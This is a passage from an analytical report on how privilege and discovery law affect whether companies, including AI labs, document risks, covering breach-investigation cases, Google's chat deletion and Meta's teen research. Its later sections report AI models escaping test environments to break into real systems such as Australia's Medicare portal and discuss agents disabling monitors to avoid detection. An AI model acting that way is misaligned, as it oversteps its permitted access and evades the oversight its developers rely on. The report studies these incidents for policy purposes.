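| Evidence of purpose | The task force informed lawyers who were already defending lawsuits | The scope of work was identical to the earlier contract, and the first payments came from a "business critical" fund |
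| Who received the results | Target's lawyers, with no sharing between the two Verizon teams | The legal department, the board, regulators, the auditor and about 50 other employees |
| What the plaintiffs obtained | A report by another Verizon team, forensic images, and the chief executive's updates to the board | Mandiant's report and material from two internal investigations |

Capital One lost because it couldn't show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuit had been expected. Proskauer's *District Court Affirms Order Requiring Production of Cyber-Investigation Report* (2020) stresses that the judge relied on the combination of facts and did not forbid companies to use their regular investigators. The judge also cited a case in which the health insurer Premera had put its lawyers in charge of an investigation already under way. The investigators'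 work stayed the same, so the change of supervisor did not make it privileged. The magistrate judge declined to order Capital One to produce the materials "related" to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*.

Target succeeded partly because it had given the plaintiffs the forensic images and the other Verizon team's report. Keyes found that the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from those materials, so they had no substantial need for some of the protected emails.

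The lab's root-cause report resembles Capital One's. A lab whose agent has deleted a customer's orders needs to find out why, whether or not the customer sues, and its engineers need the answer most. If the engineering team writes the report as it would after any serious failure, a court would probably order the lab to produce it, even if the team sent a copy to the legal department.

A lab could have a stronger claim to privilege if it hired lawyers to investigate and litigated in a court that reads the privilege more broadly. *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, protected two law firms' investigations of an alleged bribery scheme at an Ohio utility. The trial judge had ordered FirstEnergy to hand over the investigation materials because it later used the findings for business decisions. The appeals court said the privilege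 depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, and that almost any company in such trouble will also have business reasons for seeking it. It also rejected the idea that a lawyer's account of what happened falls outside the privilege, remarking that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts," as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025).

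This is hard to reconcile with the Capital One judge's attention to who received the report afterward. But FirstEnergy faced criminal subpoenas and, soon after, eight lawsuits, and the plaintiffs conceded that it wouldn't have investigated without the criminal case. A lab facing only one angry retailer has a much weaker claim that its investigation was mainly legal.

### A privilege for self-criticism

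A few courts have protected a company's examination of its own mistakes even when no lawyer was involved. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a malpractice suit over a patient's death in 1966. The plaintiff requested the minutes and reports of staff meetings where doctors had reviewed the hospital's care. A federal judge denied the request in 1970. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* quotes the judge's explanation that "constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension." An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1973.

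This became known as the self-critical analysis privilege, and the argument for it is almost the same as the argument for protecting AI monitoring records. A 1994 federal ruling, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter (1995), described the same dilemma for companies investigating accidents.

Most courts have nevertheless refused to adopt the self-critical analysis privilege. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to create a privilege for a university's confidential reviews of its professors. Sills Cummis (2007) reports that many lower courts took this as a reason to reject the self-critical analysis privilege too. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the privilege does not protect voluntary safety reviews done before an accident, because companies have many other incentives to conduct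 them. That ruling weakens a lab's case for protecting a flag like the one on March 3.

State courts have often rejected the privilege too. California's courts have done so because state law lets only the legislature create new privileges. Foley & Lardner's *Different Standards for Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* describes a 2015 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court also refused to recognize it, joining states such as Indiana and Rhode Island. Legislatures can still create such a privilege, as Congress did for hospitals' safety reports.

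The privilege has not quite disappeared. In 2006 a federal magistrate judge in New Jersey used it to protect an accounting firm's report on a drug company's sales practices. But the judge in *Morgan v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1998), a case about reports on a train accident, complained of a "vast array of inconsistent decisions" on whether the privilege existed at all. The lab's lawyers would have little to lose by arguing for it, but they couldn't responsibly tell engineers to rely on it when deciding what to write down.

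The 1994 ruling compared this privilege to Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove that a defendant was negligent. If on March 25 the lab blocks its agent from deleting any database, the retailer can't use the block to prove to the jury that the lab was careless the day before. This removes one reason to delay a repair. But the rule only limits what the jury hears, so the retailer can still learn about the block in discovery. It can also mention the block at trial for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that no such safeguard was feasible. Rule 407 wouldn't cover a partial fix that the lab made between the flag and the deletion, and many courts treat an investigation report as separate from the repair that followed it.

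### How a lab could lose its lawyer's memo

After the retailer threatens to sue, the lab's lawyer sends the chief executive a memo estimating the lab's chance of losing and recommending a settlement. Both protections should cover this memo. The lab could still lose them through **waiver**, which happens when a party discloses privileged material or relies on it in court.

OpenAI came close to losing the confidentiality of its lawyers' messages. In 2018 one of its employees downloaded pirated books from the site Library Genesis, and OpenAI used them in two training datasets that it deleted in 2022. When authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers told them that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use." OpenAI later tried to withdraw that statement and said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose the relevant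 messages with its lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she thought the messages were probably evidence of willful infringement, which can greatly increase damages.

Stein set the order aside in February 2026. He held that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had waived nothing by mentioning it. Wang had also reasoned that by denying willful infringement, OpenAI was effectively claiming to have acted in good faith, which made its lawyers' advice relevant. Stein disagreed, reasoning that the authors had to prove willfulness and that OpenAI could deny it and present facts against it as long as it offered no evidence about whether it believed its conduct was legal. He agreed with Wang that the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud did not apply, but said OpenAI's lawyers had improperly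 told a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts.

The lab in the database case could likewise deny that it was negligent and keep the memo secret. But if an executive testified that the lab had kept the agent running because it believed its contracts allowed this, the retailer could demand to see the legal advice behind that belief.

A lab can also waive the privilege outside court, by sharing a document too widely. Eichen and colleagues warn that giving privileged material to a regulator may waive the privilege, sometimes for related documents too. Most federal appeals courts won't let a company show a privileged document to the government and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Circulating the memo to employees who don't need it can also destroy the privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company generally has to disclose the material to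 an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it.

A lab can still tell a regulator what happened. According to Haynes Boone's *Importance of Attorney Oversight to Maintain Privilege Over Internal Investigations*, *FirstEnergy* allows limited disclosures to investigators and auditors if the company shares factual findings and leaves out its lawyers' advice about them. In *Mobley*, Beeler held that Workday did not waive privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet." A lab can therefore probably announce that it monitors its models' reasoning without having to disclose a privileged study of the results.

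### Two-track testing and its cost

Eichen and colleagues advise AI companies to copy Target. They wrote before *Mobley*, when no court had ruled directly on privilege for red teaming (deliberately provoking a model to find its flaws). They propose two separate tracks of testing. On the business track, engineers measure how well the model performs and fix problems in the usual way. On the legal track, outside counsel directs a different team to look for specific legal risks, such as copyright infringement or discrimination. If the company hires an outside firm, the engagement letter should say that the work is meant to support legal advice, and the report should connect each finding to a legal consequence.

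After the deletion on March 24, the lab could have its engineers write an ordinary root-cause report, knowing that the retailer will probably read it. Its outside lawyers could hire other specialists to examine whether the lab broke its contracts or ignored a warning. The lab would have a good chance of withholding that second report from the retailer.

Two investigations cost more than one, and the second team may not know the lab's systems. Capital One complained that the ruling against it would push companies either to stop keeping investigators on retainer or to hire unfamiliar ones in an emergency. The judge replied in a footnote that a company could use different vendors, different teams or a different scope of work. Sullivan & Cromwell thought this was often more complicated in practice.

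Keeping the second report privileged also means showing it to fewer people. Eichen and colleagues recommend limiting access to a group "as small as possible", mostly people who deal with the legal risks. Suppose the lawyers' specialists discover that the agent tends to delete databases after a particular error message, and the engineers have missed this. The lawyers can tell a few engineers what to fix, but if they circulate the full analysis to everyone who builds agents, they give the retailer an argument that it was an ordinary business document. *FirstEnergy* weakens that argument in some states, but a cautious lawyer would still limit who sees the report.

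Eichen and colleagues say it is also safest to disclose nothing from the legal track to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. After the July intrusion, OpenAI published lines from its agents' reasoning, and outside research groups examined the incident. A lab that had placed its whole investigation on the legal track would have had a strong reason not to publish such lines or allow outside scrutiny. It might not have a full written report either, since Sullivan & Cromwell advises companies to consider whether they need one, and researchers have found that breach lawyers change what investigators write.

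Two-track testing would not have protected the March 3 flag anyway. The engineer who closed it thought it concerned a harmless mistake in a test database, and a lab that receives thousands of such flags can't call outside counsel about each one.

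## Have other companies stopped recording risks because of lawsuits?

Fear of lawsuits has led some companies to write less about their own failures. The best evidence comes from data breaches. Lawyers who work on them have told researchers that they often keep investigators' findings out of written reports. There is less evidence that companies avoid looking for problems, though documents from the lawsuits against Meta contain some signs of it.

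### What breach lawyers keep off the page

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Recording made people uncomfortable, so one of the researchers took notes instead. The researchers later sent all the interviewees a summary of their findings and made only minor changes in response.

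All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, explaining that "in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups."

Several lawyers blamed the courts, especially the Capital One ruling, for the decline in written reports. One said they used to get a written report about 75% of the time, but had gone without one at least 75% of the time since the ruling. This is one person's recollection, but it is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after measurement.

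When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped draft it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. One lawyer's standard reply to a list of them was "that's great but don't put those in the report." If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a second breach may exploit one of the other six, and a jury will then see from the list what the company ignored.

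Some of the missing text probably wouldn't have been useful. Lawyers complained that investigators padded their recommendations to sell more services, and early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive immediately concluded that the hackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed the breach had started before anyone compromised that machine.

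But the lawyers also chose which incidents to document based on how bad the findings were. They were more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good, and several said they would avoid one when it had been extremely poor. One lawyer wanted full reports only for incidents that hadn't affected anyone outside the company, because nobody would sue to see them. An AI lab that followed this advice would document its near misses in detail but record almost nothing about its worst control incidents.

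The investigators thought the lack of a written report made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. A company with no report can't check a year later whether it has made the recommended changes, and the people who heard the spoken briefing may have left. IT managers lose a document they could have used to argue for a bigger budget. Some advice is impractical to give aloud, such as a list of 7,000 network addresses to block. Investigators also said lawyers often garbled technical recommendations when passing them on. Many of the lawyers considered spoken briefings good enough, although several disagreed.

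Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches, so their evidence that security suffered is the opinion of people in the industry, some of whom write reports for a living. Their evidence that companies wrote less down is much stronger. It also shows that companies shared less, since insurers and regulators said they struggled to get information from the lawyers in charge. Companies still investigated, though perhaps less thoroughly, because investigators were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers hadn't requested.

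### When the privilege causes the damage

Some of these practices exist because lawyers were trying to qualify for the existing privilege, which complicates the case for a legislature to give breach investigators a stronger one. To keep an investigation from looking like an ordinary business service, lawyers left out general security advice and restricted the findings to a small group. Some asked the employees who knew the company's systems best to leave a call as soon as they had answered the lawyers' questions.

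As Capital One had warned, many lawyers also preferred to hire an investigator who had never worked for the company and so had to learn its network during an emergency. Sending every request through a lawyer caused further delay, and one investigator warned that short-lived evidence might disappear in the meantime.

If companies had no hope of privilege, their lawyers would still have a reason to avoid damaging reports, but much less reason to hide them from the company's own engineers. A privilege that applied whether or not a lawyer ordered the work would also remove the reason to hide them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar privilege for breach investigations. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

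The vast majority of the lawyers they interviewed also said that companies did not commonly run two-track investigations after a breach. Target ran two because the credit card companies required an independent one.

### Checks made before anything goes wrong

Most of the transcripts a lab monitors are not the subject of a lawsuit. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a routine check, such as a risk assessment or a penetration test, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its systems. Courts rarely treat the results as privileged, so if fear of legal discovery stopped companies from looking for risks, we would expect them to avoid these checks.

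Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this danger was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of finding weaknesses far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would use the results. A few lawyers worried that the lack of privilege discouraged some clients from testing. No in-house general counsel took part in the study, so it may have missed companies that quietly decided against a test.

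The lack of privilege had a clearer effect on what the testers wrote. Several lawyers said part of their job was to prevent assessments that made a client look bad. They objected to red "high-risk" labels, partly because they thought testers exaggerated dangers to win more work. One lawyer received an assessment so bad that he or she told the testers not to finish it and to "keep this in draft form." Another said particularly negative reports never reached the client. In those cases, the company may not have learned what the testers found.

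If labs behave the same way, they will keep running their monitors, and the damage will be to what people write about the flags.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's antitrust case shows how a company can discuss sensitive subjects without keeping a record, though the case doesn't concern safety. According to the law firm Sidley, Google's lawyers gave employees live training in written communication called "Communicate with Care." Legal Dive reports that the policy told employees to copy a lawyer on certain emails so that the emails could become privileged. Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless someone turned on the "history" setting. Google had done this since 2008 and continued after it received a legal hold notice in the government's search case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*.

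In a suit by Epic Games and others over Google's app store, about 360 Google employees were under a legal hold. Google could have preserved all their chats but let each employee decide which ones to keep, according to Winston & Strawn. FBT Gibbons reports that one employee, in a chat with the history turned on, reminded colleagues to "be mindful of putting anything discoverable here."

After a hearing on the missing chats, Judge James Donato wrote in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (Donato, 2023) that Google had "falsely assured the Court" that it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence, according to Legal Dive. He later approved an instruction allowing the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, a critic's account, quotes him as calling the instruction a proportionate response to an "intentional failure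 to preserve relevant evidence."

Other judges also criticized Google, including Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case and was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions in his 2024 decision because they would not have changed his view of Google's liability. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google stopped the daily deletions just before the government moved for sanctions, nearly four years after it should have started saving the messages.

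This is a clear case of a company keeping fewer records. Automatic deletion alone is weak evidence that lawsuits were the reason, since companies have ordinary reasons to delete old messages. Stronger evidence is that Google left the setting on for people under a legal hold, and that employees talked about discovery when deciding what to type. They don't seem to have discussed less as a result, because Donato found that they used the chats for substantive business topics. Engineers at an AI lab could easily discuss a flag in automatically deleted chats too.

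The privilege also made Google's surviving records worse. If employees copy a lawyer on an email because it is sensitive rather than because they need legal advice, nobody can tell from the label "privileged" which messages are really about the law.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta faces thousands of lawsuits claiming that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and hid the harm to young users. In one of them, brought by the District of Columbia, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back, saying they were privileged. The documents contained messages between Meta researchers describing advice from the company's lawyers. The researchers wrote them between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits.

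In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to produce the documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* She relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't cover legal advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or, in the District, certain other serious misconduct. She noted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

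Williams found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on improper advice and did not decide whether it had. In January 2026 she refused to reconsider. The same month, two California courts considered the same four documents and declined to apply the exception, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) recounts. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes at length from the federal court's June 5 order.

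| Document | How the D.C. judge described it | What the California federal court concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing evidence that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it | Researchers discussed changing a study proposal but in the end left the language alone |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits | Meta discussed a redesign of the study with its lawyers, and earlier versions of the study documents still exist |
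| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The slides changed over time, but Meta kept the versions from before the advice |

The California court reasoned that Meta had destroyed nothing, since anyone could compare the versions from before and after the advice. It ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and warned that its conclusion would not hold if they did not exist. In July, the District's highest court refused to cancel Williams's orders. It held that Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. That standard is demanding, so the decision did not settle which reading of the documents was right.

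The California approach works well when there are two versions of a slide to compare. It gives less protection when a lawyer persuades a company not to do a study, because a study that never happened leaves no evidence to destroy. The Los Angeles state court held that the ordinary attorney-client privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the company doesn't destroy or conceal evidence. Plaintiffs may still tell the jury that a company changed its research or kept it private, but they can't see the legal advice behind that choice, even if the advice was not to study a risk.

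It isn't clear that lawsuits led Meta to stop recording risks. Document 3 is the most direct evidence, but it seems to concern a study that was redesigned, not canceled. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents made public in October 2026 show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. A company could have many reasons for that, including avoiding bad publicity. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in August a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because a famous leak had shown that people would misrepresent it. That is an argument for sharing less research, and it concerns journalists and critics more than legal discovery.

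The other documents are about what people wrote down. If the D.C. judge's description is right, lawyers wanted researchers to soften or omit what they knew, although the researchers didn't always comply. No one has shown that any of the four examples involved keeping fewer records.

Meta lost verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles in March 2026, according to *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026). In August it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which ended a federal trial in its second week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the states' investigation followed newspaper reports that began in 2021. Another company might conclude that Meta should have acted on its researchers' findings, or that Meta should never have hired them.

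In September, after the settlement, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

### How common is this?

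Nobody knows whether lawsuits have led other companies to stop recording risks. Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews can't establish how widespread a practice is or what causes it. They add that breach lawyers may emphasize confidentiality partly because it keeps them in charge. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many of them ended without a written report.

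The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the District's highest court that lawyers "routinely" warn companies about creating documents that a plaintiff might obtain. It cited a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The Chamber was supporting Meta, so it had a motive to present such advice as normal, but the advice probably is common. Some of it, such as telling employees to say when they are only giving an opinion, should make records more accurate.

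Lawsuits can both overstate and understate how often companies stop recording risks. Google and Meta are unusually large targets for lawsuits, so their lawyers may have been more cautious than those at an ordinary company. But courts mostly learn about advice that someone wrote down. Meta's lawyers became the subject of a ruling because the company's researchers repeated their advice in messages.

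The interviews and court cases don't include a comparison group of similar companies that had no reason to fear discovery, so it's hard to tell how much more people would write if the law protected what they wrote. Breach lawyers were also trying to keep bad news from regulators and the press, and a privilege limited to private lawsuits would not remove that motive.

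## What do AI labs monitor and disclose today, without a special privilege?

AI labs already monitor their models without any special privilege, so their recent conduct is a partial test of whether fear of lawsuits stops them from looking for misbehavior. During 2026 they extended their monitoring, searched old transcripts and published some embarrassing findings. They also discovered several serious incidents late, and some labs then took weeks to tell anyone outside the company.

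### What the labs look at

OpenAI didn't monitor its hacking evaluations until after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had also added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run immediately if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

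Chris Painter, the president of the research group METR, told Congress in October that leading labs rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they are testing, because people can't sift through so much data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports this testimony and new federal guidance that warns labs against relying on AI monitors alone. The typical monitoring record is therefore one model's assessment of another, and it may include no human comments.

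OpenAI evidently keeps its internal transcripts for months. After the Hugging Face breach, it searched what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs," according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By August 12, the search had found a June 19 break-in at an Australian government website. If OpenAI had deleted its research transcripts after 30 days, as it does by default with business customers' abuse-monitoring logs, the transcript of that break-in would have been gone by July 20 and the search might have missed it.

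The search is the best evidence that fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop a lab from looking. Every run that OpenAI reread could have revealed another victim who might sue. The search was also expensive. OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, according to an earlier story linked in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

But OpenAI began the search after the Hugging Face breach was public, and the other victims might have found the intrusions in their own server logs. Staying ignorant would have gained OpenAI little and would have looked terrible later. A lab deciding whether to monitor a new kind of agent when there has been no public incident is under much less pressure, so the search is weak evidence of what such a lab would do.

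A lab can also use transcripts to clear itself. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Anthropic said at the same Australian hearing that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. It could not have given that answer if it had kept no transcripts. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it unless they can read the transcripts too.

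### How long the news took

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organizations or websites. The table shows the incidents with the clearest order of events. The dates for the Australian agencies come from Information Age and from *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The account of Google's Gemini comes from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

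| Incident | When it happened | How the lab found out | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | No monitor was reading the transcripts; one team had seen an agent break similar rules in late May | OpenAI announced it in July |
| OpenAI model breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | Search of old runs, by August 12 | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10; the prime minister told the public about two weeks later |
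| OpenAI agents use an exposed key at the Victorian Department of Health | June | Same search, mid-August | OpenAI told the department on September 10 |
| OpenAI model retrieves system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | Same search, mid-August | OpenAI told the bureau on September 18 |
| OpenAI agents try and fail to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Same search, mid-August | OpenAI told the institute on September 24 |
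| Gemini hacks three companies | Summer | An outside lab was running the test | Google told the public nearly two months later, after a reporter asked |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

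The agency waited 83 days for OpenAI's email. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, and it spent at least 29 investigating or deciding what to say. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (Associated Press, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026).

### Were the lawyers responsible?

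Slow detection caused about two-thirds of the Medicare delay, and nobody has suggested that legal advice slowed detection. OpenAI found the break-in when the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to reread old runs. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI, which was running billions of agent tasks, hadn't yet built monitors that could catch this kind of behavior as it happened.

The 29 days are harder to explain. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Members of parliament also asked Kwon why OpenAI had sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon said staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.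 Kwon added that internal communication about the breach "could have been much better."

Neither explanation mentions lawyers or lawsuits. This is weak evidence that lawyers played no part, because an executive apologizing to a parliament has little reason to volunteer that the legal department delayed the notice. A cautious lawyer might well advise finishing the investigation before telling anyone. But a cautious engineer might also do this, and the order of the notices suggests that OpenAI was working through the cases by severity. It started with the two agencies where its models had exploited a security weakness and ended with the institute where the agents had failed to get past the controls.

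The extra time didn't make the notice accurate. In the September 10 email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An imperfect warning would have been more useful to the agency in mid-August than in September, because the hole in its portal was open the whole time. But a lawyer could take the contradiction as a reason to say less in a first notice, since a plaintiff could read both documents to a jury.

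Some of the delay happened in Australia. The agency's security team noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Google's conduct looks more deliberate, since it spoke publicly about Gemini's intrusions only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. But a desire to avoid bad publicity is enough to explain that. A privilege would keep Google's internal file from plaintiffs, but Google would still have just as much reason to avoid the publicity.

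In a different kind of failure, one OpenAI team noticed the improvised message board in late May, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. Existing attorney-client privilege could make such failures more likely, because it gives companies a reason to show sensitive findings to as few people as possible.

Labs may also fear these lawsuits less than the argument for a privilege assumes. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone. They point to the main federal anti-hacking law, which requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Hugging Face or another victim could still sue for negligence, but most of the known intrusions exposed no personal data, and negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses.

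### What they publish

Labs now publish a good deal about their models' misbehavior. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI published damaging lines from its agents' reasoning about the Hugging Face breach.

In early September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, involving a German wiki, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). On September 16, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

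The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it. Kwon told the Australian committee in October that OpenAI had changed its procedures to report data security incidents immediately, and that it would support an Australian law requiring such reports. This statement is some evidence that OpenAI is not determined to keep incidents quiet, although any other answer would have been poorly received at the hearing.

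Labs have published material that plaintiffs could use, even without a privilege, but their disclosures are far from complete. Google commented when a reporter called, and OpenAI searched for other victims after an intrusion had already become public. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that outside researchers have found more incidents that they attribute to OpenAI-linked agents. Many of the labs' own researchers told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, or said elsewhere that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

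Published incidents also don't show what a lab decided not to look for. If one lab left its hacking evaluations unmonitored because a lawyer worried about the records, and another did so because its engineers were busy, both would publish nothing about those evaluations, and an outsider couldn't tell the two labs apart. OpenAI left its evaluations unmonitored until July, and no public evidence suggests that a lawyer recommended it. But ordinary attorney-client privilege would probably cover any such advice, as a Los Angeles court held for Meta's lawyers' advice about the direction of its research.

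### Laws that require a report

No federal law generally requires a lab to disclose that its model behaved dangerously in a test. Merken and Scarcella describe several narrower duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If a break-in exposes only system files at an organization that isn't the lab's customer, it can easily fall outside both requirements.

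Three states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and the European Union has a similar rule.

| Law | What a lab must report | Deadline | Other duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
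| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Largest developers must publish a safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Safety framework and an annual independent audit |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Developers must also track and document incidents |

The state laws place their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. California's law sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations. It also requires these developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

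California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard.

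A lab would often have to read the model's reasoning to decide whether the part about deception applied. An agent that disables a monitor to work faster looks, from the outside, much like one that disables it to avoid being caught. Whether a 15-day deadline starts may depend on whether an engineer writes "it was trying to fool us" or "unexpected change to logging settings." The lab therefore has a reason to describe its flags blandly, even without the threat of private lawsuits.

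The deadlines also start only when the lab discovers the incident. Suppose the Medicare break-in had qualified and OpenAI discovered it on August 12. A report to California would have been due on August 27, and a 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15. Both dates are well before September 10, although these laws send reports to state officials, not to a foreign agency with a vulnerable portal. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A lab that monitors less will discover less and have fewer reports to file, so a duty to report can discourage monitoring, as a lawsuit can, unless the law also requires monitoring.

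*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. The law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. The report warns that California will still need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That seems right, because the most alarming incidents of the law's first year probably didn't qualify for reporting.

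SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries about internal use from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by asking the state. In the EU, officials must keep the information they receive under Article 55 confidential. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit could still ask the lab for its copy of the report and the internal analysis behind it.

### Rules about evidence

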